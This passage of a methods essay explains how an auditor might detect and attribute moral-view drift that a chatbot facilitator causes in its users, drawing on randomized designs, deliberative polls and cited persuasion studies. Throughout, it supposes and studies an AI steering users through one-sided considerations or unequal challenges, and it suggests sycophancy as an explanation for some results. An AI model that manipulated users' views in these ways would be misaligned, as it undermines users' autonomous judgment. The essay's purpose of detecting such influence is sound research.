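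They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and grouped similar concepts into a tree, with small clusters inside larger ones. For the main analysis, they kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, starts with two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The researchers find the smallest cluster that contains both, and divide the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that cluster. This ratio is high when the two concepts are closely related. Averaging it over many pairs gives:

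lineage diversity = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(number of concepts in the tree)

Suppose a tree has 100 concepts in ten clusters of 10, one of which covers duties to other people.

| Pairs of concepts in users' messages | Average ratio | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No pair shares a cluster | 1 | 1 |
| Half the pairs share a cluster of 10 | 5.5 | 0.63 |
| Every pair shares a cluster of 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
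| Every pair is the same concept twice | 100 | 0 |

The researchers then fitted one curve to the diversity scores before each version change and another to the scores after it, and tested whether the slope changed where the curves met. This *regression kink design* relies on the assumption that most other influences, such as a growing user base, change smoothly and so do not suddenly change the slope.

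On the main measure, diversity turned significantly downward at all three version changes with data. For a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the downturn was significant on all six measures the researchers tried, which included other ways of calculating diversity and other selections of conversations. For a January 2024 version, the downturn was significant on only two of the six, and on one of the others diversity seemed to turn upward (p = 0.06).

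The trends over the whole year also conflict. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly in conversations with GPT-4 and rose significantly in conversations with GPT-3.5. Users may have given the two models different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

A change in who was using the site could also produce a bend, so the researchers ran regressions on the most active 1% of users that compared each user with themselves over time. They estimated how diversity changed with the number of version updates so far, adjusting for the date, language, length of conversations and other factors. All six measures fell with more updates, but only two fell significantly (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). For the main measure, which had data on 181 users, p was 0.07. Neither significant result would remain significant after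 a simple correction for six tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0083. The six measures also come from overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

These regressions can also attribute an existing decline in diversity to the updates, because the number of updates rises with the date. If diversity was already falling along a curve, a straight-line adjustment for the date would account for only part of that fall. One check is to repeat the tests on dates when no version changed. If many of those dates also show significant bends in the trend, the bends at the real version changes are weak evidence that the updates had an effect.

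Users who switch models also complicate the audit. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become habitual with the old model but grew much more varied when they started using the new one, as it does for newcomers. If that experimenting then faded, the records would appear to show a loss of diversity. These users also chose to switch, so they probably differed from those who stayed with GPT-3.5.

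Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity drops when new versions arrive. They recommend that the companies that run chatbots conduct randomized trials.

#### What a test of direction would need

Like homogenization, a fall in lineage diversity does not show the direction of drift. Diversity would fall whether users who once wrote about both family and strangers came to write only about strangers or only about family. The measure also counts the concepts people mention, not the positions they take, so it does not distinguish an opponent of abortion from a supporter if both write about abortion.

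To test direction, an auditor would have to measure the defaults of the old and new versions on a set of moral statements. The auditor would also have to code the positions users take on those statements instead of the concepts they mention. The change in defaults then predicts which way users should move on each statement. The table shows an example without noise.

| Statement | New default minus old default | Change in users' average position |
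|---|---|---|
| Family statement | −20 | 1.0 |
| Statement 2 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Statement 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Statement 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

Users moved up on all four statements, even the family statement, where the default fell by 20 points. A line through the four data points has a slope of 0.05, which is the estimate of λ, and an intercept of 2 points, which is the change that all the statements share, perhaps because of news or a different mix of users. The line needs an intercept because there are no randomized arms to cancel this shared change. A simple before-and-after comparison would leave the shared change in and suggest that users moved away from the new default on the family statement.

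News could still mislead the auditor if it affected the statements in the same pattern as the change in defaults. This is less likely with dozens of statements than with four. The auditor also has to measure the old version's defaults before the provider retires that version.

### Trends over time

Gradual trends are the weakest evidence because many things change over months. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users had left feedback, and found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was steepest after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to any model version, partly because different kinds of users may have started leaving feedback.

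People's standards can also change while the model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The study included only pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that called both answers bad still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Among voters tracked for at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month, though the study identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

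The researchers removed most of this trend by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracting that estimate from the results for the model in question. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A service can do something similar by keeping a small random share of its users on the old version after an update, since any change among those users cannot come from the new version.

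New users can create a trend in a service's records even when no individual user changes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined 1,712 people who used an online practice platform both before and after the release of ChatGPT. They did not move toward the style of practice associated with AI. The difference between the two periods came mainly from people who joined later and already practised differently.

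The average can also shift if users with different views leave at different rates, as with dropout in a survey. If half of A's users are at 30 on the family statement and half at 70, and 5% of the lower half but only 3% of the upper half leave each month, the average rises by 2.5 points in a year, about as much as the drift an auditor might expect. Following the same people over time avoids this error, but those who stay may be unusually receptive to A.

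### Turning conversations into positions

Paying people to read millions of conversations would cost too much, so a language model usually has to classify the positions users take. Its random errors make drift harder to detect. If the model sorts messages into two sides and is right 85% of the time on each, the measured difference between two groups of users shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the audit needs about twice as many users to detect it.

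Bias in the coder is more dangerous. A user might write, "I suppose a hungry child matters just as much, but he's still my son." A coder that favours impartiality could count this as agreement with the family statement. If it makes this mistake equally often for both versions of a facilitator, the error cancels in the comparison. But users may pick up phrases from the facilitator, and a coder that shares the facilitator's leanings may read those phrases as stronger agreement than people would.

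Using a coder from another company may not help, because commercial models often share leanings. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral score 40 actions by US presidents twice a day for 30 days. All five gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only about 4% of cases. Two such coders could agree and still share an error, though the scores are not necessarily wrong.

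The auditor therefore needs people to code a random sample of messages from each group, without knowing which version the user had. Sharma and colleagues, who used one Claude model to rate conversations with other Claude models, report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a person's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a coder that was always one level too lenient would also meet it.

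The human sample can also correct the coder's average, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* used it to combine a limited number of user ratings with ratings that a statistical model predicted for other conversations. For an audit, the calculation is:

corrected average = coder's average for all messages + average of (human rating − coder's rating) in the sample

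Suppose the coder rates 10,000 messages from users of each of two versions, and the averages are 62 and 56. In samples of 300 messages per version, people's ratings average 4 points lower than the coder's for the first version and 1 point lower for the second. The corrected averages are 58 and 55, so half of the 6-point difference came from the coder. If the gaps between human and coder ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the remaining 3-point difference runs from about 0.5 to 5.5. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of messages rated by people, so coding more messages by machine would hardly narrow the interval.

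#### Whose words are they?

Text that a user has approved may still be mostly the model's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to rate a political proposal, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from the person's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the person was asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI-written paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own.

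A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had written. With AI assistance, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Readers' ratings of the writers' confidence also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 24.1 to 20.5. In a follow-up, warning 669 other writers about such distortions did not reliably make them edit more.

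An auditor who coded these paragraphs as the writers' own words could find a change of view where there was none. If the assistant makes each user seem 4.5 points further toward their own side, and 80% of users start on the same side, the average appears to move 2.7 points toward that side. But the auditor cannot dismiss the approved text either, because when writers preferred the AI's version, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own.

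The safest text to code is what users type in a new conversation before the facilitator replies. The auditor should leave out anything a user has pasted in and check the rest for phrases from the facilitator's earlier answers. Occasionally asking users for a rating from 0 to 100 would avoid much of this work.

### Memory and personalization

Many services now let a model remember earlier conversations or use a profile of the user, so the facilitator may have a different default for each person. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests for this kind of change by having a model rate its agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, carry out a task that adds to its context, and then rate the statement again. An auditor could compare the ratings A gives with an empty memory to those it gives with memories typical of different kinds of users. If A's default is 80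 with an empty memory but 40 for users who have often defended putting family first, predictions that assume a default of 80 for everyone would be wrong for those users.

Memory also makes the effects of a version change harder to detect. If the service gives the new version summaries that the old version wrote about each user, the old version's leanings may continue to affect the new one. Comparing established users with new users, who have no such summaries, can show whether this matters.

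The effects of personalization on users are easy to confuse with the effects of getting used to a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for daily conversations about relationships. One remembered earlier sessions, one had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and one had neither. The analysis included 992 people. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent. Personalization made no detectable difference to either.

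People also reported following more of the chatbot's advice over time, whichever chatbot they had, so if a service adds a memory feature and its users then follow more advice, the feature may not be the cause. In the first session, people with a personalized chatbot followed less of its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalize may explain the difference. The study did not measure moral positions, so whether memory increases or reduces drift is still unknown.

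### When an audit expires

An audit's results apply to the facilitator that users had at the time, and a provider can change it without telling the service. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models act as investors and decide how much money to give startups whose founders differed only in name and university. When Facchini repeated the test a year later, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, a version of GPT-4.1, still had the same dated name, but its overall pattern of biases had changed significantly (p = 0.005). For example, its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, though no single change was significant under the strictest statistical test.

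Providers' stated notice periods for retiring or replacing models ranged from none to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than its policy promised. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses shows it.

Ordinary chat services can change even faster. During the 30 days of Vasilyev's study, three of them shifted noticeably:

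- Mistral moved the account to a new system, and the chatbot's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The main visible sign was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data on six days, and on those days it wrote longer comments and rated proposed reforms as less contested.
- Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days, with no change in what it reported about itself.

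For every conversation, the service should therefore record:

- the model it requested, the model the provider reports having used, and any code the provider returns to identify the configuration
- the full instructions, settings and tools, with a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character
- whether the model had access to memories or a profile, and which version of the model wrote them
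- the date, the version of the interface and the version of the model that codes users' positions

Facchini's first round of tests did not record which model the provider had used, so no one could tell whether the provider had replaced GPT-4.1 or only changed how it ran. Recording the model's name is not enough, however, because Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the name in its responses stayed the same. The service should also give the facilitator a fixed set of contrast items every day, in several wordings. If the answers move by more than their usual daily variation, the auditor should treat later responses as coming from a new facilitator.

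Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes instead of once a year. An audit of the old version may still indicate which way the new one leans, but probably not how strongly. All 16 of Facchini's runs of the original test, across models from five companies, favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the preference varied from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations.

### Privacy and consent

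To detect a revision in the records, an auditor has to follow the same person across conversations. Conversations about moral questions can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexual life, or the details of a family quarrel. Privacy restrictions kept Sharma and colleagues from linking conversations from the same person.

A company can reduce the risk to users' privacy by coding their positions inside its own systems and giving an outside auditor only the averages for large groups. The auditor should be able to check the code and the human-labelled sample, since the company has an interest in the result. That sample should include only conversations from users who have agreed to let someone read them.

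When the company plans a randomized release for an audit, it should ask for consent before assigning anyone a version. If it asks afterwards, people who dislike the version they got may refuse more often, and the groups will no longer be comparable. Asking first limits the findings to people willing to take part, but the comparison among them remains fair. Akbulut and colleagues also told participants afterwards which chatbot they had used, including those who left early, and offered to delete their data. They removed one person's data at that person's request.

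Outside researchers can sometimes study a chatbot without the company's records. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for volunteers. It could randomly assign volunteers to different instructions and ask them for ratings. This would let researchers run an experiment during ordinary use of a commercial chatbot, outside the provider's control.

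## Telling bias from the effect of good arguments

Suppose the auditor has shown that A causes its users to drift toward its default on the family statement. One of those users, the mother who paid for piano lessons, now thinks the money should have gone to the famine appeal. She may have assumed that A knew better than she did. Or A may have raised a consideration that she had overlooked and was right to find convincing. Or A may have raised considerations on only one side. Even if each of them was sound and she weighed them carefully, A would still have steered her by leaving out the other side.

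A company should want to correct drift that comes from deference or one-sided questions, but it would be odd to protect users from good arguments. The ratings look the same in all three cases, so the auditor needs other evidence.

### Comparing drift with deliberative polls

An auditor can avoid deciding which moral views are right by using the views people reach after careful discussion with one another as the standard. Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench does this for policy views. It relies on the *deliberative poll*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change with more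 time and information.

Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans, asked each for their views on one topic, and randomly assigned them to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model and the rest talked with it about travel. In the policy discussions, the researchers instructed the models only not to reveal their name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

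For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the poll. The two tended to go in the same direction for both the general political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who talked about travel, the association was not significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue with the model, rather than thinking about it independently, caused the changes. Comparison with the travel group cannot rule out independent thinking as the cause, because that group's members spent their ten minutes thinking about travel. People who reflected on the proposals alone might also have moved in the same direction as the polls. The travel group was also only a third as large as the other, so noise was more likely to hide an association in it.

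After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was significant compared with people's earlier answers but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers suggest sycophancy might explain this, though they did not test it. Another possibility is that poll participants meet people who disagree with them, while someone talking to a chatbot may never hear the other side.

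The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Even if the correlation between first and second answers was 0.8, two models would have had to differ by at least about 0.36 standard deviations on a proposal for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An auditor should expect smaller differences, which the study would have missed.

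#### The case for this standard and the objections

The standard is attractive mainly because people who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree on a fair way to discuss one. Participants in a deliberative poll also learn about the subject, hear from opponents, and mostly change their minds for reasons they endorse. The fictional service could hold such a poll on its own ten statements. If the panel moved toward A's default on the family statement and away from it on another, drift among users on the second statement would need more explanation than drift on the first.

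Even a careful poll is not neutral, because somebody has to choose what goes in the briefing materials. If the people who write them rely on many of the sources in the models' training data, the poll and the models may share a slant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that curation is a problem and that deliberative polling comes from a Western liberal tradition that not everyone accepts as a standard.

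Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Simulating a new poll with language models is not yet a substitute for running one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each of six models simulated 498 citizens based on real participants' survey answers. Among real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.2%. Among the simulated citizens, support initially ranged from 28.7% to 89.0% depending on the model, and after three rounds of debate it was below half for all six models.

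A model might also do better than a poll, for example by supplying an important fact that the panel never heard. It would then be a mistake to penalize the model for moving users the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence separately, and would be especially concerned about one that benefits the company that makes the model.

Finally, agreement in direction does not show that people changed their minds in the same way. The correlation will be just as high if users defer to a model whose defaults happen to match the panel's conclusions. It is also unaffected by a shift that all the proposals share, such as a model moving users 3 points further toward agreement than the panel on every proposal. The auditor should therefore compare the size of the shifts too.

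These policy questions also depend partly on facts that people can learn. Fewer such facts bear on whether strangers' needs count as much as one's family's, so a panel's change of view on that statement may be harder to interpret as an improvement.

### Whether advice needs reasons to persuade

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deference from responding to reasons. Most people defer to a physicist who tells them that there are more than four phases of matter, because the physicist seems to know. A person responds to reasons when a friend points out that an expensive mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat ride to work. They can see that for themselves, even if the friend knows nothing about bikes. People often defer and respond to reasons at the same time.

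If reasons persuade people, advice should be less persuasive without them. Landes and colleagues tested this with 663 people in the UK. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants judged what the person should do on a scale from −50 (self-interested) to 50 (altruistic). They then had several exchanges with an AI adviser on other matters, saw its advice to take the self-interested option, and judged the dilemma again.

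| Advice | Example of its content | Average movement toward the advice |
|---|---|---|
| With good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education, and the uncle will understand | About 10 points |
| Without reasons | A recommendation, then a neutral summary of the situation | 7 points |
| With absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated | −7 points |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the recommendation as long as it seemed good enough, and stopped deferring when the accompanying text was obviously wrong. Absurd reasons even appeared to push people away from the recommendation, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution. No group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so it is unclear how far people would have moved without it.

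Reasons may have mattered more in this experiment than this conclusion suggests. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 7 points for the effect of adding good reasons, so reasons might have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The reasons also may not have been very good. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, readers rated the quality of self-interested advice of this kind at an average of 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. The version without reasons also reminded people that the laptop would sell for $300 online, which is the main reason to sell it there, so people may have supplied that reason themselves and responded to it.

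Two other experiments in the paper tested whether people defer to advisers they regard as reliable. In the first, 189 people read the same advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both equally. In the second, 490 people received advice about a dilemma from an adviser that had first given them either useful answers or nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose colleagues were not doing their share. They thought much less of the nonsensical adviser, but its advice about the dilemma moved them about as much, so if they were deferring, it was not because of the adviser's record.

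#### Stronger evidence from one dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, give a tighter estimate of how much reasons add to the effect of advice. They asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, and came with or without an argument. The table shows the share who then thought pushing him was right.

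| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The gap measures how much people followed the advice. Averaged over the two sources, it was about 6 points smaller when the advice included an argument, with a 95% interval from roughly 16 points smaller to 3 points larger. The arguments can therefore have added very little to an effect of more than 50 points.

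Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a painful choice, though in the abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, they say only that it might. This explanation may not apply to guided reflection, which users begin because they want to think. The arguments in the study were also only a few sentences long and concerned a dilemma whose main considerations, one life against five, are obvious from the start.

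The experiment gives auditors a reason not to rely on users' own explanations. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they followed it no more often. Among those who followed the advice, people who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who believed the same words came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6 when it included an argument). The researchers think people were justifying their choice after making it. This comparison includes only people who followed the advice, so the two groups may not be alike. But Landes and colleagues also found that people who saw good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, although they had not moved significantly further than people who saw none.

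#### When reasons do matter

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), participants in Moscow heard a supposed AI give unpopular answers to moral dilemmas, either without justification or with a sentence or two of it. Those who heard justifications conformed much more (d = 0.80), though with about 40 people per group, this may well be an overestimate. The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret, because the paper uses the distance from answers derived from a control group and treats a smaller distance as more conformity.

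The best evidence that reasons matter comes from outside morality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people talk with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed, and removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points out of 100. Telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference (11.6 points), and neither did warning people that it would try to change their minds. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced belief by only 3.8 points. That version also told more stories and appealed more to empathy, so the lack of evidence and reasoning was not the only difference. Still, the AI's say-so was not enough to produce most of the effect.

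Evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory, but two people can agree on every fact about the famine and still disagree about the piano lessons. Deference may therefore play a larger part in moral advice than in arguments about conspiracy theories. Guided reflection differs from both kinds of experiment because the facilitator mostly asks questions, so users can defer to it only if they work out which answer it favours.

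The service could adapt this approach by comparing ordinary A with two other versions, one that asks the same questions but never recommends a revision and one that recommends a revision without giving reasons. The service would need far more people than Costello and colleagues did. Most of their altered versions had about 130 participants each, enough to detect a loss only if it exceeded half of an 11-point effect. If ordinary A moves users by 3 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.66, the service would need about 1,600 users per version to detect a halving of the effect.

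An alternative is to vary the recommendation and the reasons independently. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, using dilemmas such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. An adviser can recommend the promotion because it is good for the person's career, or because the extra money will help them care for the children. Combining two recommendations with two values gives four replies, which the researchers used to find out which advisers people prefer. When choosing whom to ask, the 121 participants most often picked the adviser who appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured (40% of choices).

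They did not measure whether anyone's view changed, but an auditor could do so by randomly assigning the four replies. If users move toward the recommendation whatever reason the reply gives, they are probably deferring. If they move only when the reason appeals to something they already care about, they are responding to reasons. The argument may still be a bad one, since a persuasive model could learn to present any recommendation in terms of each user's values.

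### Tests an auditor can add

#### A session with the opposing facilitator

People often change their answers when a chatbot opposes them. Some participants in Tamura and colleagues' experiment reversed their judgment after a single counterargument. In Wolff's 2026 dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, people who had already decided a dilemma were much less likely to stick to their decision after receiving advice against it, whether from an AI or a person. A shift toward A's default might be just as easy to undo.

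To find out how much of A's effect lasts, the service can give some of A's users a session with B a week later and compare them with users who reflected alone before their session with B. Both groups have just talked to B, so any remaining difference comes from the earlier session with A. The service can measure how much of B's effect lasts by comparing users who talked to B and then A with users who reflected alone and then talked to A.

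If the effect of the first session disappears, users were probably following whichever facilitator they had talked to last. But an effect that persists doesn't show that good reasons produced it. Suppose every session moves users a tenth of the way toward the facilitator's default, regardless of the arguments, and all users start at 50. A user who talks to A, whose default is 80, rises to 53, and then falls to 49.7 after talking to B, whose default is 20. A user who talks only to B falls to 47. The difference is 2.7 points, so 90% of A's 3-point effect persists without anyone evaluating an argument.

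An asymmetry is more informative. If A's effect persists after a session with B but B's effect does not persist after a session with A, people who have heard both tend to side with A. This may be because A has better arguments or just because it argues more skillfully.

The auditor can also test whether a facilitator steers users by leaving things out. After the session, a random half of each arm reads the same list of considerations, with equal numbers written by people on each side, and then everyone rates the statement again. If the difference between A's and B's users shrinks much more among those who read the list than among those who didn't, the difference came largely from what the facilitators had left out. The list should contain strong versions of both cases, because a weak argument for one side could create a new bias.

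#### Reversed wording

On some questions, A's lean changes with the wording. If users' answers follow that change, this is the clearest evidence of bias among these tests. Even if they don't, users may still have deferred to A on questions where its lean stays the same across wordings.

#### Defending the view later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found some changes that lasted for weeks, but a lasting change is not necessarily a considered one. The auditor can learn more by asking users two weeks later to explain their rating and answer an objection to it without the facilitator.

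Users should also judge some new cases that test whether they are applying the reason they give. Suppose the mother now says that a hungry child's need is just as great when the child is far away. She should be less inclined to send the money if the distant child also has enough to eat and only wants piano lessons. If she would still send it, she may have accepted the conclusion without the reason for it.

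Coders should again work blind, and the auditor should compare whole arms of the study. The people who reflected alone are the benchmark, because many people cannot explain even moral views they have held all their lives. A good defence is still imperfect evidence, since users may repeat the facilitator's phrases or think of reasons after changing their minds.

#### Equal challenge to both sides

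The auditor can use pairs of simulated users who argue equally well for opposite views and count how often the facilitator challenges each. Coders should also rate how strong the challenges are, because a facilitator could challenge one user with a strong argument and the other with a token question.

Unequal challenge can be justified. If one person thinks pain matters less in people of another race and another person disagrees, a good tutor would press the first person harder. But the service should have to justify any imbalance on contested statements like the family statement.

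Challenging both sides equally can also produce net movement. Suppose 700 users put family first and 300 count strangers equally, and challenges change the minds of 10% of each group. Seventy users move toward counting strangers equally and 30 move toward putting family first, a net movement of 40 users. If B challenges people in the same way, its users will show the same movement, so it will not appear in the difference between A and B.

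### Two patterns of results

The table shows two sets of results the service might get for the family statement. In both, A initially moves users up 3 points relative to the control arm and B moves them down 3 points.

| Test | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's effect that remains after a session with B | 0.3 points | 2.7 points |
| B's effect that remains after a session with A | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
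| Users' answers to the roommate question follow A's lean when the wording flips | Yes | No |
| A's users who can defend their rating two weeks later (40% in the control arm) | 41% | 52% |
| Simulated users whom A challenges: family first / strangers equal | 80% / 40% | 61% / 59% |

The first pattern is evidence of bias. Users mostly follow the latest facilitator, they defend their ratings no better than people who never used a facilitator, and A challenges one side twice as often as the other. The roommate question shows that A can move users for reasons unrelated to the merits. However, users may have only been trying to please each facilitator, without ever changing their views. A's position on the family statement could also still be correct, since a biased process can lead people to a correct conclusion.

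In the second pattern, more of A's users can defend their ratings, and A's effect mostly lasts after a session with B, while B's effect does not last after a session with A. This supports the view that many of A's users met considerations they still found convincing after hearing the other side, but it does not show that those users were right. B may be a poor advocate, so the auditor should repeat the test with a version of B instructed to make the strongest case for putting family first. A and B may also overlook the same consideration, which is a reason to include the list written by people.

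The auditor also needs enough users to distinguish 2.7 points from 0.6. If changes in a single rating have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, the auditor needs about 1,900 users in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Suppose the second pattern holds, except that A challenges 80% of the users who put family first and 40% of the others. A's users would be responding to reasons, but A would also be steering them by challenging one side more often. The service could instruct A to challenge both sides equally often and then repeat the comparison. If the drift fell from 3 points to 1, about 2 points would have come from the unequal challenges.
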